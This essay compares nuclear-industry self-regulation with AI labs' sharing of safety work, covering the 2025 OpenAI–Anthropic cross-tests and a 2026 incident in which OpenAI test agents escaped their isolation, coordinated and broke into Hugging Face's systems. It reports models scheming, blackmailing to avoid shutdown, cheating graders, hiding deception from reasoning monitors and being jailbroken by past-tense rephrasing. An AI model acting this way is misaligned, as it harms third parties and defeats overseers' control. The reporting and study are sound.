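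Devanney sees INPO as a success of self-regulation. No law or executive order created it, and he considers its inspectors far more competent than the NRC's. The NRC's chair, Ho Nieh, partly agrees, telling Camacho that INPO's process is "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does". Both may be right about the inspections, but skill doesn't give an inspector the power to close a plant, and the insurance that Devanney stresses depends partly on a federal liability law.

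Industries without such a regulator have done worse. After a gas leak at Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984, chemical companies set up a programme called Responsible Care, also to protect a shared reputation. King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, found that its American members improved their environmental performance more slowly than chemical companies outside it. The oil spill commission gives two more examples. In 2004 American regulators let large investment banks assess their own risks, then abandoned the scheme as a failure four years later, during the financial crisis. Electric utilities managed toxic coal ash under a voluntary plan until a dam in Tennessee gave way in 2008. The commission wanted a body like INPO for offshore drilling, but its co-chair, William Reilly, wanted it "very strongly backed by a regulatory authority" (Insurance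 Journal, *Commission Weighs Self-Governing Body for Oil Drilling Safety*, 2010).

The industry's self-regulation now faces a new test. The NRC plans to inspect plants less often, and Nieh justifies this by citing the industry's own safety culture. Meanwhile, dozens of companies, many of them startups, want to build new kinds of reactor. In April 2026 only one of the nine companies in a federal pilot programme for such reactors had joined INPO's programme for suppliers. An adviser to one of the others, Aalo Atomics, said it was too early to commit fully to INPO's framework without knowing how the NRC would oversee small commercial reactors. Many of the companies developing new reactors are still years from generating electricity and may join later. Nuclear News' *TerraPower becomes first advanced reactor company to join INPO* (2026) reports that TerraPower became a full member in July.

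Self-interest was enough to get nuclear plant operators to found a club and be candid with each other, but it probably would not have been enough to deal with a member that ignored the others.

AI developers prefer to compare themselves with airlines. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, cited the airline industry as a precedent for cooperation among OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026). American airlines do share safety data and avoid competing on safety. *Flying Is Safe Thanks to Data and Cooperation*, an article on what AI could learn from airlines, traces this to the Commercial Aviation Safety Team, formed in 1997, whose members include the aviation regulator and NASA. By contrast, the standards body that the AI companies are planning would start without government oversight, according to The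 Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*.

### Operators across the Cold War divide

In April 1986 a reactor exploded at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, and spread radioactive material across Europe. Operators from both sides of the Cold War founded the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO) at a meeting in Moscow three years later. Its members review each other's plants and share reports of events, much as INPO's members do. INPO runs one of WANO's four regional centres, in Atlanta.

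Governments own many of WANO's members. Its Atlanta centre has two Chinese state-owned companies among its members and has supported the start-up of several of their reactors. State ownership alone evidently does not prevent even rivals from sharing safety work. These operators sell electricity in different countries, and what they learn from each other about running a reactor has little military value. An accident in one country can also harm operators in others. Camacho notes that the 2011 accident at Fukushima, in Japan, halted an expected revival of nuclear power in the United States and led Germany to give it up.

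WANO is weaker than INPO because no world regulator can close a plant that ignores WANO's reviewers. Fukushima's operator was a WANO member when the accident happened. Governments can also restrict what operators exchange. INPO's policy is to give WANO all its guidelines and event reports, but American export controls have led it to share less in recent years.

### Locks for nuclear warheads

A permissive action link is a coded lock that prevents anyone from arming a nuclear warhead without authorisation. The first versions, in the early 1960s, were fairly simple. Later ones disable the weapon after too many wrong codes and sit deep in the warhead so that a thief cannot bypass them.

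President Kennedy ordered the locks in 1962 for American warheads in Europe, some of which were mounted on allies' aircraft and missiles. Since then, the United States has had to decide several times how much to tell other nuclear powers about the locks.

| Recipient | What the United States provided | What it held back |
|---|---|---|
| NATO allies, from 1962 | Locks on American warheads stationed with them | The codes |
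| France, 1970s | Hints on whether French designs were on the right track | American designs |
| Soviet Union, 1960s | The idea of the lock and the reasons for it | Hardware and designs |
| Russia, 1990s to 2014 | Money and equipment to secure warheads and nuclear material; exchanges between weapons laboratories | Warhead designs |
| China, from the 1990s | Exchanges on guarding nuclear material; a joint training centre | The locks and how they work |
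| Pakistan, after 2001 | About $100 million in equipment and training to guard its arsenal | The locks and how they work |

The Soviet case fits the self-interest prediction well. A Soviet officer who fired a missile without orders would probably have fired it at the United States or an ally, so the United States benefited from locks on Soviet missiles no matter how hostile the two governments were. A lock does not increase a missile's range or explosive power, and the United States gave up almost nothing by describing the idea. John McNaughton, the Pentagon's chief lawyer, described it in a public speech in December 1962 that he meant the Soviets to hear. The Soviet Union developed its own locks, though it might have done so anyway.

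In a 1971 agreement, both governments undertook to maintain and improve their precautions against accidental or unauthorised use, each "as it deems necessary". Unlike INPO, which inspects its members' plants, neither government gained a right to check the other's precautions. This was about as much as two hostile governments agreed to at the time.

Even warhead locks can strengthen a rival somewhat, because a government that trusts its locks can spread its warheads over more bases and keep more of them ready to fire. Officials who would rather a rival kept its weapons in a few depots may not want to make them safer to deploy.

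### Why some transfers failed

In *Keep your enemies safer* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding compares American decisions about sharing nuclear safety measures with the Soviet Union, Russia, China and Pakistan. He argues that a state that wants to help a rival must also be able to do so without giving away secrets. Some safety measures are simple enough to pass on as an idea, but more complex ones depend on know-how that engineers pick up by working closely together, which may reveal how their weapons are built. Ding therefore expects complex transfers to need strong ties between the two sides' scientists, who can build trust and work out what is safe to discuss.

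China asked for help with the locks in the early 1990s. By then the locks were complex and closely tied to warhead design, so the Clinton administration refused, fearing China would learn too much about American weapons. Scientists from the two countries' weapons laboratories did work together for a few years on guarding nuclear material. The collaboration ended in the late 1990s, amid accusations that China had stolen American warhead designs.

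Hecker (2026), in *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation*, recalls that China began as a latecomer eager to learn from the United States, which led in every area of nuclear work. In such a relationship, most of the secrets at risk belong to the more advanced country. The two governments still opened a training centre for nuclear security near Beijing in 2016. But according to NTI (2026), a non-profit that works on nuclear risks, strategic competition has since derailed official contacts, and only meetings of experts continue.

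By contrast, Hecker had helped start exchanges with Russian weapons laboratories soon after the Soviet collapse, when he ran the one at Los Alamos. Both sides had decades of experience and secrets to protect. Russia also needed the money, and the United States feared that warheads or bomb material would go missing. Scientific ties made the cooperation possible, and it lasted about twenty years, until relations broke down over Ukraine and Russia ended most of the work at the end of 2014.

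The United States and Pakistan distrusted each other. Sanger and Broad reported in The New York Times in 2007 that the Bush administration had considered sharing the locks with Pakistan after the attacks of September 11, 2001, but had decided that the law did not allow it. The Non-Proliferation Treaty bars the United States from helping countries outside the five recognised nuclear powers to acquire nuclear weapons. Pakistan suspected that American locks might contain a hidden switch that could disable its warheads.

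Ding's explanation fits these cases, but the cases are few and differ in several ways. A spying scandal hurt cooperation with China, and a treaty was an obstacle to helping Pakistan, so it is hard to tell how much the complexity of the locks mattered. The recipient's need did not decide the outcome in either case. American officials worried a great deal about Pakistan's warheads being stolen, but still withheld the locks designed to prevent a thief from using them.

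### How AI differs

American reactors stand at a few dozen known sites, and inspectors can visit them all. A frontier model, by contrast, is a file that a thief can steal by copying. Its developer can run thousands of copies at once, all with the same flaws. Once a developer releases a model for anyone to download, it cannot take the model back or make every user install a fix. The closest equivalent to a permissive action link would be a safeguard inside the model, but people who have the file can often train such safeguards away.

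AI also changes much faster than nuclear power. INPO could build up its standards over decades because American plants use a few known designs and their reactors stay in service that long. Developers release new frontier models every few months, so an INPO-style inspection every two years would miss several generations. The oil spill commission saw a milder form of this problem in offshore drilling, where companies keep moving to new places with new equipment. It also noted the government drilling regulator's warning that inspections might expose technical secrets that companies wanted to keep from competitors. AI developers resemble oil companies more than electric utilities in both respects.

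The third difference is how the commercial benefits of safety work affect cooperation. INPO's advice also made plants more productive, which helped cooperation because each utility gained from the advice and lost nothing when a distant plant ran better. Dual-use safety methods for AI also improve the product, but AI developers sell to the same customers, so this benefit gives them a reason to keep a method private. Possible military use gives governments a further reason not to share these methods with each other.

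Ding's distinction suggests which kinds of AI safety work rivals could still share. A developer can describe a dangerous behaviour, or the idea of a test for it, about as easily as McNaughton described a lock. But it may not be able to show a rival how to train that behaviour out of a frontier model without also revealing how to train the model.

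## Labs testing each other's models and sharing research

American AI labs already share descriptions of dangerous behaviour and tests for it. In the most direct example, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's models in summer 2025.

### The 2025 cross-tests

OpenAI tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, while Anthropic tested OpenAI's GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. All six models were already on sale. When the results came out in August, OpenAI (2025) said it had accessed Claude through a public API, which lets customers' software use a model. Both labs relaxed some safeguards outside the models that would have interfered with the tests.

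Each lab used tests it had built for itself. OpenAI checked whether Claude obeyed its operator's instructions over a user's, resisted jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around safeguards), made up facts, or schemed. The scheming tests consisted of 13 simulated tasks, each run 100 times per model. In one, the testers gave the model an impossible programming job and checked whether it falsely reported success.

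Anthropic looked for harmful cooperation, flattery, sabotage and attempts at self-preservation. According to *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*, an unofficial summary of Anthropic's report, Claude-based agents held thousands of simulated conversations with the models. Another agent investigated each model 50 times, for about 100 turns each time.

| Behaviour | Tester | Main result |
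|---|---|---|
| Guarding a secret password | OpenAI | Both Claude models and o3 had perfect scores |
| Resisting jailbreaks | OpenAI | o3 and o4-mini did better than Claude, though grading errors explained most of the gap in one test |
| Answering factual questions without web access | OpenAI | Claude refused up to 70% of questions; o3 and o4-mini refused fewer and made more errors |
| Scheming | OpenAI | o3 and Sonnet 4 schemed least; Opus 4 and o4-mini did worse |
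| Helping with misuse, such as planning attacks | Anthropic | GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini were much more willing than o3 or Claude |
| Encouraging a user's delusions | Anthropic | Most frequent in Opus 4 and GPT-4.1 |
| Blackmail to avoid shutdown | Anthropic | Every model tried it in some scenario |

Anthropic found no model egregiously misaligned, and judged o3 better aligned than its own Opus 4 on most measures.

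OpenAI wrote that the weaknesses Anthropic had found generally matched OpenAI's existing research priorities, and that GPT-5, released earlier that month, had improved on several of those weaknesses. It most valued the unfamiliar scenarios, such as tests of whistleblowing and "bizarre behavior".

OpenAI's tests found that both Claude models were most vulnerable to harmful requests rephrased in the past tense, as if they were questions about history. The models often refused to answer, but when they did answer in one test, their ratio of right to wrong answers was about the same as o3's. When o3 planned to lie, it usually wrote this plainly in its reasoning. Opus 4 often deceived without using any language that suggested deception, which makes it harder to catch by reading its reasoning.

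Neither set of results ranks the models fairly. OpenAI had developed many of its tests by attacking its own models, so the tests may have missed weaknesses specific to Claude. Anthropic used Claude to score much of the output, and most of its test setups didn't follow the practices OpenAI recommends for using OpenAI models.

Both labs also gave up little in the exercise. Anyone who pays for access can run tests on a rival's public models. In a later project, fellows at Anthropic and researchers at the startup Thinking Machines Lab compared models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI on more than 300,000 scenarios that forced a choice between competing principles. In 2025, the labs mainly gave each other access with weaker safeguards and the right to publish embarrassing results. By the time those results appeared, OpenAI could point to a newer model.

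But even ordinary access can be sensitive. Engadget's *OpenAI and Anthropic conducted safety evaluations of each other's AI systems* notes that in the same month Anthropic barred OpenAI from its tools, after OpenAI's programmers allegedly broke its terms by using Claude while building new GPT models. Anthropic told Wired that OpenAI could still use the API for benchmarking and safety tests. The two companies evidently kept a safety exercise going through a commercial dispute.

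### The second round

OpenAI and Anthropic nearly held a second round of tests. The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other's AI* reported in 2026 that the labs had discussed it. A Chinese summary of that report, 华尔街见闻's *报道：OpenAI和Anthropic正在洽谈相互进行压力测试*, says the agreement would have been legally binding. Each lab would have had API access to the other's commercial models but not to unreleased ones, and each promised not to keep the other's data. Ehsan (2026) writes in *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI* that the talks reached the contract stage before the labs dropped the deal for unknown reasons.

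Ehsan suggests two obstacles to labs testing each other's models. A tester could use a model's answers to train a model of its own, which is called distillation. And a lab that released a model despite a rival's written warning would be in a much worse position in court if something went wrong.

Distillation is the less convincing obstacle, at least for the deal as reported, which covered only models that the other lab could already buy access to and banned keeping data. Liability is more interesting because it makes safety information legally risky to receive. A company's lawyers may prefer not to have a competitor's warning on file, particularly if the company intends to release the model anyway. The argument that safety knowledge is easy to copy depends on rivals wanting to have it.

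In July 2026 Elon Musk, who heads xAI, proposed that the leading labs hold a call every few weeks about safety and security, as Quiroz-Gutierrez reports in *Musk says frontier AI models should face peer review from rival labs*. By September he wanted them to test each other's models before release. 李 reports in *马斯克提出AI安全新思路* that Musk would address the fear of distillation by having the lab that owns the model audit the testers' logs, where an attempt to copy it should leave traces. Musk thought the labs could start immediately, without a law. He acknowledged that ignoring a rival's warning would create enormous liability, but this is partly the point of his proposal, since it gives a lab a reason to heed the warning.

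Testing before release would be more useful than the 2025 exercise, because the developer could still fix a problem or hold the model back. It would also show a competitor what the developer plans to release, and perhaps when.

### The Frontier Model Forum

Labs can also share information privately. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI safety, in July 2023. Amazon and Meta joined the following year. In March 2025 the Forum announced that all six had signed an agreement to share information about risks specific to frontier AI.

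The agreement covers three kinds of information. Members can tell each other about vulnerabilities, such as a jailbreak that works on several companies' models. They can report threats, including attempts to gain unauthorised access to a model or tamper with it. They can also share evidence that models are acquiring capabilities that could cause large-scale harm.

This is close to the self-interest prediction. A jailbreak that one lab discovers may well work on its rivals' models, and the sender gives up almost nothing by warning them. However, the Forum's public description lists kinds of information, not events that members must report. That leaves each company free to decide when a problem is serious enough to report, and to keep quiet about an embarrassing one.

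There is little public evidence of how members have used the agreement. Their best-known exchange through the Forum concerns distillation by Chinese developers, which threatens their business as well as their safeguards. The Forum doesn't publish how many warnings members send, how fast they send them or whether recipients act on them.

The government also influenced the Forum's creation. Five days before the founders announced it, they and three other companies promised the White House that they would share information on managing AI risks and set up or join a forum to do so. These promises were voluntary, but the companies faced possible legislation.

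The agreement also left out some of the least careful developers, which a lab worried about accidents should most want to reach. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), a comparison of labs by an advocacy group, gave failing grades to xAI, the Chinese developer DeepSeek and France's Mistral. None of the three took part in the 2025 cross-tests or was among the six companies that signed the Forum's agreement.

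### Joint papers and early access to a model

Researchers at competing labs also write papers together. In July 2025, staff from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other organisations published a paper on monitoring models' written reasoning for signs of bad intentions. They argued that this monitoring is useful but fragile, because changes in training could make the reasoning unreadable or misleading, and they asked developers to consider that risk before changing their methods.

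This paper is more closely tied to shared self-interest than most. If one lab gained an advantage by training its models in a way that hid their reasoning, its rivals would be under pressure to follow, and all of them would then lose a means of oversight. But the paper was not binding, and the labs gave up no secrets by signing it.

In October 2025, researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind released another joint paper, *The Attacker Moves Second*. They tried to break 12 published defences against jailbreaks and similar attacks, and got past most of them more than 90 percent of the time. The defences came largely from academic papers, so the labs shared their skill in attacking without revealing weaknesses in their own products.

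Anthropic took a bigger step in April 2026 with Project Glasswing. It gave selected companies access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model it had not released publicly, so they could find and fix flaws in important software before attackers with similar models exploited them. The partners included Google, Microsoft and Amazon, which develop their own AI models.

Anthropic let competitors, including Google and Amazon, use its unreleased model Mythos, something neither the 2025 tests nor the abandoned deal provided for. But both companies are large investors in Anthropic and supply it with computing power, so they gain when it does well. OpenAI, Anthropic's closest rival, was not among the launch partners. Anthropic provided access so that the partners could secure their software, rather than to check whether Mythos itself was safe. It also had a commercial reason to demonstrate the model to large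 customers.

### What labs keep to themselves

Labs disclose much less about how they train their models. The average score on Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index, which rates companies on what they reveal about their models, fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, partly because the criteria and the set of companies changed. Training data and computing power were among the subjects companies revealed least about.

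Labs also limit who sees a model before its release. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, describes reports from September 2026 that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic would let the British government's AI Security Institute test its new model. It was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined. The institute sells no competing product, so fear of helping a rival doesn't obviously explain the refusals.

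Both labs have also sought considerable control over what outside evaluators may publish, citing trade secrets, according to Stan (2026) in *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says*. Some of what evaluators see is legitimately secret, but a lab that can remove trade secrets from a report may be tempted to remove embarrassing findings too.

The same pressure affects labs' own researchers. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had tightened its vetting of papers and could delay those on strategically important work by six months. One researcher told the newspaper that the company had blocked a paper showing that Gemini was less capable or less safe than its rivals, and another on vulnerabilities in OpenAI's ChatGPT, which it feared would look like a hostile act. A person close to DeepMind replied that it routinely publishes on security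 flaws after notifying the affected company. If the researcher's account is right, rivalry can lead a lab to withhold warnings about its own model to protect sales and about a competitor's to avoid a quarrel.

Nobody has a good measure of whether labs are publishing a larger or smaller share of their safety research. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) counted 80 relevant papers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI between January 2022 and July 2024, which shows that labs share a substantial amount. But a rising count could just mean that labs had hired more safety researchers. Measuring openness would also require the number of finished results that labs kept internal, which they don't publish.

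### The race to the top

Labs can also influence each other by example, which Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls a "Race to the Top". When candidates join Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He writes that after a few candidates do this, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Customers and the press sometimes have a similar effect.

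Competition for staff can lead a lab to copy a rival's safety practice without a shared danger, even if it thinks an accident is unlikely. But this rewards practices that recruits can see, such as a published policy or a well-known research team, over careful internal procedures that nobody hears about.

If Anthropic cared only about recruitment, it would want to remain the only lab with the attractive practice, since it would lose its advantage once rivals copied it. Telling rivals exactly why they lost a candidate makes sense mainly for a company that wants the practice to spread. Amodei's account therefore relies on one lab having motives beyond self-interest, after which competition leads the others to adopt the practice.

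The record partly supports him. In 2023 METR, a non-profit that evaluates models, proposed that developers publish policies on how they will keep the risks of their models acceptable. Its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* traces the practice. The first developer piloted a policy that September, and eventually twelve had them. Competition for staff may have contributed, and governments did too. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish such policies.

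A lab may also copy only part of what a rival does. After Anthropic promised to admit embedded evaluators, OpenAI's Sam Altman pledged to do the same, but Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, judges that the agreements OpenAI signed in November fall short of the access Altman promised. The labs have also differed on slowing down. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that OpenAI paused some work in August 2026 because its upcoming model might pose critical cybersecurity risks, days after Anthropic insisted that its own safety measures were good enough for it to continue.

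Labs can also follow one another in dropping restrictions. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers note that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all once banned military uses of their models, but gradually reversed course between 2024 and 2026. Not every lab responds to the pressure to improve, either. Meta rose from sixth to fourth place in the index in summer 2026, but xAI fell from fourth to seventh.

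### Why labs share

The labs' concern for their reputations explains their public cooperation at least as well as does fear of an accident that would hurt them all. The cross-tests produced two public reports and much favourable coverage. They examined models that were already on sale, and the two labs involved had the most to gain from looking careful.

Researchers' own norms probably matter as well. Many researchers come from universities, where they earn credit by publishing, and they have friends at other labs. These norms would explain why joint papers continue while the companies compete for customers. But norms alone would lead researchers to publish advances in capability as freely as safety work, and their employers, who decide what gets published, now keep many of those advances secret.

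Shared self-interest explains the private exchanges better. A lab that fears its rivals' accidents should be willing to warn them about a jailbreak in secret, because the warning protects the public even if nobody praises the sender. A lab that wants only a good reputation gains nothing from a secret warning. The Forum's records could therefore help distinguish the two motives, especially if they showed how often members report their own failures.

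If fear of accidents drives sharing, labs should share more as their models become more powerful and dangerous. Glasswing fits that pattern, but the second cross-test collapsed even though its terms were modest and both labs had been through the process before. Unless we know why the labs gave up, we can't easily say whether their motive was too weak or their lawyers were too cautious.

The strongest evidence would be a lab helping a careless competitor. Suppose Anthropic found a serious flaw in one of xAI's models, privately explained how to fix it, and never mentioned it in public. Concern for its reputation could not explain that help, and professional norms could explain it only if Anthropic's researchers had acted on their own initiative.

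## The OpenAI–Hugging Face incident and the planned standards body

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They injured nobody and did little economic damage, but many people in the industry took the attack as a sign that a worse accident could happen at any frontier lab. If fear of a shared accident makes competitors cooperate, AI developers should have cooperated more after the attack.

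### What the agents did

An AI agent is a model that can act on its own, for instance by running programs. OpenAI was measuring how well its agents could break into software, using exercises so hard that some may have no solution. The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access, but they got around both restrictions. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents stuck on an exercise began to leave messages for others, pool their discoveries and divide up the work. They then compromised parts of OpenAI's own research systems as well as Hugging Face's, where they obtained some private data. A few agents declined to take part, writing in their reasoning that the attack was unethical.

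Two METR employees and a contractor for Redwood Research, an AI safety group, wrote METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Greenblatt (2026), one of the three, writes in a summary with the same title that about 1,200 agents used an unauthorised message board between July 7 and July 13, and that 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Most agents had already found a way to cheat on the exercises. They attacked mainly to learn how the automatic grader worked, because they expected it to reject answers obtained by cheating, but OpenAI's version of the grader did not check for this. Greenblatt adds that the agents rarely seemed to be trying to deceive people.

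A lab can warn its rivals about an accident only after noticing it, and OpenAI noticed late. In late May, one of its teams saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet, but the leaders who dealt with a related security problem in early July did not know how much this mattered. Hugging Face announced the break-in on July 16. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) recounts that OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer, to ask whether the attack had affected its data. OpenAI traced the attack to its own agents on July 20 and admitted it publicly on July 21.

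### What OpenAI shared

In August OpenAI published a 37-page report, and METR and Redwood published another 91 pages. Much of this material is useful to other labs. OpenAI traces the agents' behaviour to four habits: cheating to earn a reward in training, persisting with tasks that look impossible, communicating without permission, and adopting goals from one another. OpenAI had software that monitors models' reasoning, but had not run it on these tests. It estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. In later tests, the models' tendency to attack computer infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100 when OpenAI ran them with ChatGPT's instructions and software.

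Another lab can apply these lessons with little effort, and they would hardly help it sell a better product, so a self-interested developer should give away lessons like these. Sharing them also caused OpenAI some embarrassment, since it conceded that early signs should have led it to act sooner. It could hardly have kept its role secret for long once Hugging Face had gone public, but it disclosed much more than its role, including what its own staff had missed in May.

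The investigators took no payment and received about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' raw reasoning, which OpenAI normally hides from customers. Their agreement with OpenAI covered only the agents' behaviour in the Hugging Face attack. It excluded the quality of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the breach and the planned repairs, so other labs can't learn from the outside report whether OpenAI's fixes work. Nearly all the transcripts came from a single week, although the agents had been using message boards since May and went on attacking OpenAI's systems after that week. Forlini notes that OpenAI did not publish the instructions it had given the agents, and that Hugging Face's account contains more technical evidence.

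Other labs had such problems too. METR had already documented dozens of cases, across all the major AI companies, in which agents clearly violated the intentions of their developers or users. It called on companies to log these incidents and investigate the worst of them in depth (The Decoder, *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*). In October, Anthropic disclosed that its AI had sent a false homicide tip to the Philadelphia police and interacted improperly with government websites. The White House responded that companies must report security incidents and remedy the harm, and that this was "not optional" (VandeHei and Allen 2026, *AI takes on great experiment in self-rule*). Because of this demand, incident reports made since then are weaker evidence that companies share information voluntarily.

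### The employee letter and Amodei's plan

The employees' letter *Pacing the Frontier* appeared on July 28, a week after OpenAI's admission. It asked the American government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (quoted in MLex's *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development*, 2026). Staff of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and smaller labs such as Thinking Machines signed it, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026), and so did Amodei. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, a blog post from July 29, reports that OpenAI and Anthropic then endorsed the letter as companies.

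The endorsement committed them to little. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) describes a request for tools to slow AI development if that ever becomes necessary. The letter did not call for any lab to slow down immediately, and it called on governments as much as companies to build the tools.

Amodei went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on September 12. He argued for slowing down because AI had begun to speed up the development of its successors and because the Hugging Face incident had shown what a large group of misaligned agents might do. Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months such a group could take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He thought an extra year or two of safety research before models reached critical capabilities could greatly reduce the danger.

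His plan has three steps:

1. Embedded evaluators: each frontier company admits outsiders to check its safety practices, report incidents and assess how it trains its models.
2. Coordination among democracies: frontier companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this is legally difficult and needs government support.
3. Global coordination: democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

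A company can take the first step alone, which Anthropic promised to do. The second needs its rivals and the third needs their governments.

Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, supported the call for a slowdown, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). On September 23 Altman told the UN Security Council that OpenAI would slow down. But Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, called the warnings irresponsible and unscientific, and President Trump dismissed them as hoaxes.

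### The Standards Authority for Frontier AI

Three days after Amodei's essay, OpenAI's Chris Lehane said the company had been working with Anthropic and Google on safety for several weeks. Claims Journal reported that he saw no need for an antitrust exemption. The Information's *Inside the AI Industry's Behind-the-Scenes Push to Police Itself* also reports that the labs had begun discussing a standards body before the essay.

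The idea came from Hassabis, who in July had called for an American organisation that would test the most powerful AI systems before release, with most of its money probably coming from the industry. His model was the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the body through which American brokerage firms regulate themselves. The Trump administration was considering something similar, according to Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026), published on July 20, the day before OpenAI admitted its role in the attack.

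The three labs at first wanted the government to oversee the new body. 李's *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a Chinese summary of reporting by The Information, says the White House drafted an executive order, but the plan stalled after Huang and Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, publicly opposed it. The White House then told Google, Anthropic and OpenAI to agree on standards among themselves before the government stepped in any further.

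In late September The Information reported that the three would go ahead without government oversight and hoped to launch by the end of the year or early in 2027. They tentatively called the body the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. According to 李, it would:

- support testing by third parties before a developer deploys a model;
- set rules for how developers report safety and security incidents;
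- spell out how labs should carry out promises they have already made voluntarily;
- certify independent auditors.

The working group had not decided whether the Authority should test models itself. The Commerce Department already has a centre that tests models, but some members thought the centre lacked the resources. Membership was also undecided. The group expected to leave Meta and many developers of open models, which anyone can download, out of the first round of assessments, but the standards could later cover their models if those became capable enough.

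The founders had also not said how the Authority would enforce its standards (Stan, 2026, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*). The comparison with FINRA is misleading on this point. Federal law requires most brokerage firms that deal with the public to belong to FINRA, which can fine or expel them, and a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, supervises it. A lab that disliked a ruling by the Standards Authority could apparently just leave. Steele (2026), in *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader...*, concludes from the history of finance that bodies of this kind can play a narrow role but cannot replace public oversight. The nuclear industry's institute, INPO, had similar limits and relied on a federal regulator to close a plant that ignored it.

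The Authority does not seem to have started work by early December 2026. In October VandeHei and Allen wrote that the leading companies were working on different versions of self-regulation, all voluntary. Companies have agreed on joint statements more easily. In December, after two months of negotiation, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia signed the Dumfries House Principles, ten points on responsible development that grew out of a meeting with King Charles, according to LaCasse in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*.

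### Evaluators inside the labs

Anthropic did carry out Amodei's first step. In October, it announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six METR employees had access much like that of its own staff. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other outside evaluators get less access and weaker rights to publish. OpenAI followed in mid-November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which covers METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for a delay.

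The labs give up more under these arrangements than they did in the cross-tests of 2025. The evaluators can see unreleased work, and they may publish findings that the company would rather keep quiet. A lab has to trust them with secrets that would be very valuable to a competitor, which takes even more trust now that METR works inside both companies.

Karpf doubts that such evaluators can stay independent. Amodei compared them to the supervisors who work inside banks, but bank supervisors are there because the government requires it and can impose heavy fines. Karpf also worries about who would pay the evaluators. If the money came from people invested in Anthropic, he thinks the evaluators would have a reason to be lenient. If they earned a fifth of what the Anthropic staff beside them earn, they would eventually apply for jobs at the company. He expects something like the relationship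 between the energy company Enron and Arthur Andersen, the auditor that failed to stop its fraud.

METR refused payment for the July investigation, which partly addresses this concern, since an auditor like Arthur Andersen depends on its client's fees. But the refusal doesn't address the point about careers or give METR any power. An evaluator who finds something alarming can say so in public, which may be enough when a company cares about its reputation, but the company can still go ahead with the model. It could presumably also stop inviting evaluators, though that would bring some bad publicity.

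Even so, evaluators who work inside competing labs could make a joint slowdown easier to sustain, as Fudenberg and Koh suggest. Each lab could learn whether the other was keeping a promise without seeing the other's secrets. Anthropic and OpenAI had built part of the system needed to verify a joint slowdown before one existed.

### November's proposals and November's models

In November Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which outlines a law for frontier developers. It would require risk assessments, outside testing and auditing, and embedded evaluators, and would let the government block risky training. A developer would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei still considered a general pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. He said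 Anthropic had taken first steps towards following the framework voluntarily and hoped to formalise them.

Anthropic and OpenAI also released new frontier models that month, Claude Fable 5.2 on November 9 and GPT-6.2 Astra about a week later. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, gave Fable 5.2 the highest score it had recorded on its capabilities index. That score was above the earlier trend, and GPT-6.2 Astra roughly matched it.

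These releases don't prove that either company broke its promise. Amodei defines pacing as taking enough time to make models safe and letting outsiders confirm it, and a lab can do this while releasing a model every few months. But the promise is so flexible that, unless a lab states in advance what it will wait for, outsiders can't easily tell whether it has slowed down or is moving as fast as it can.

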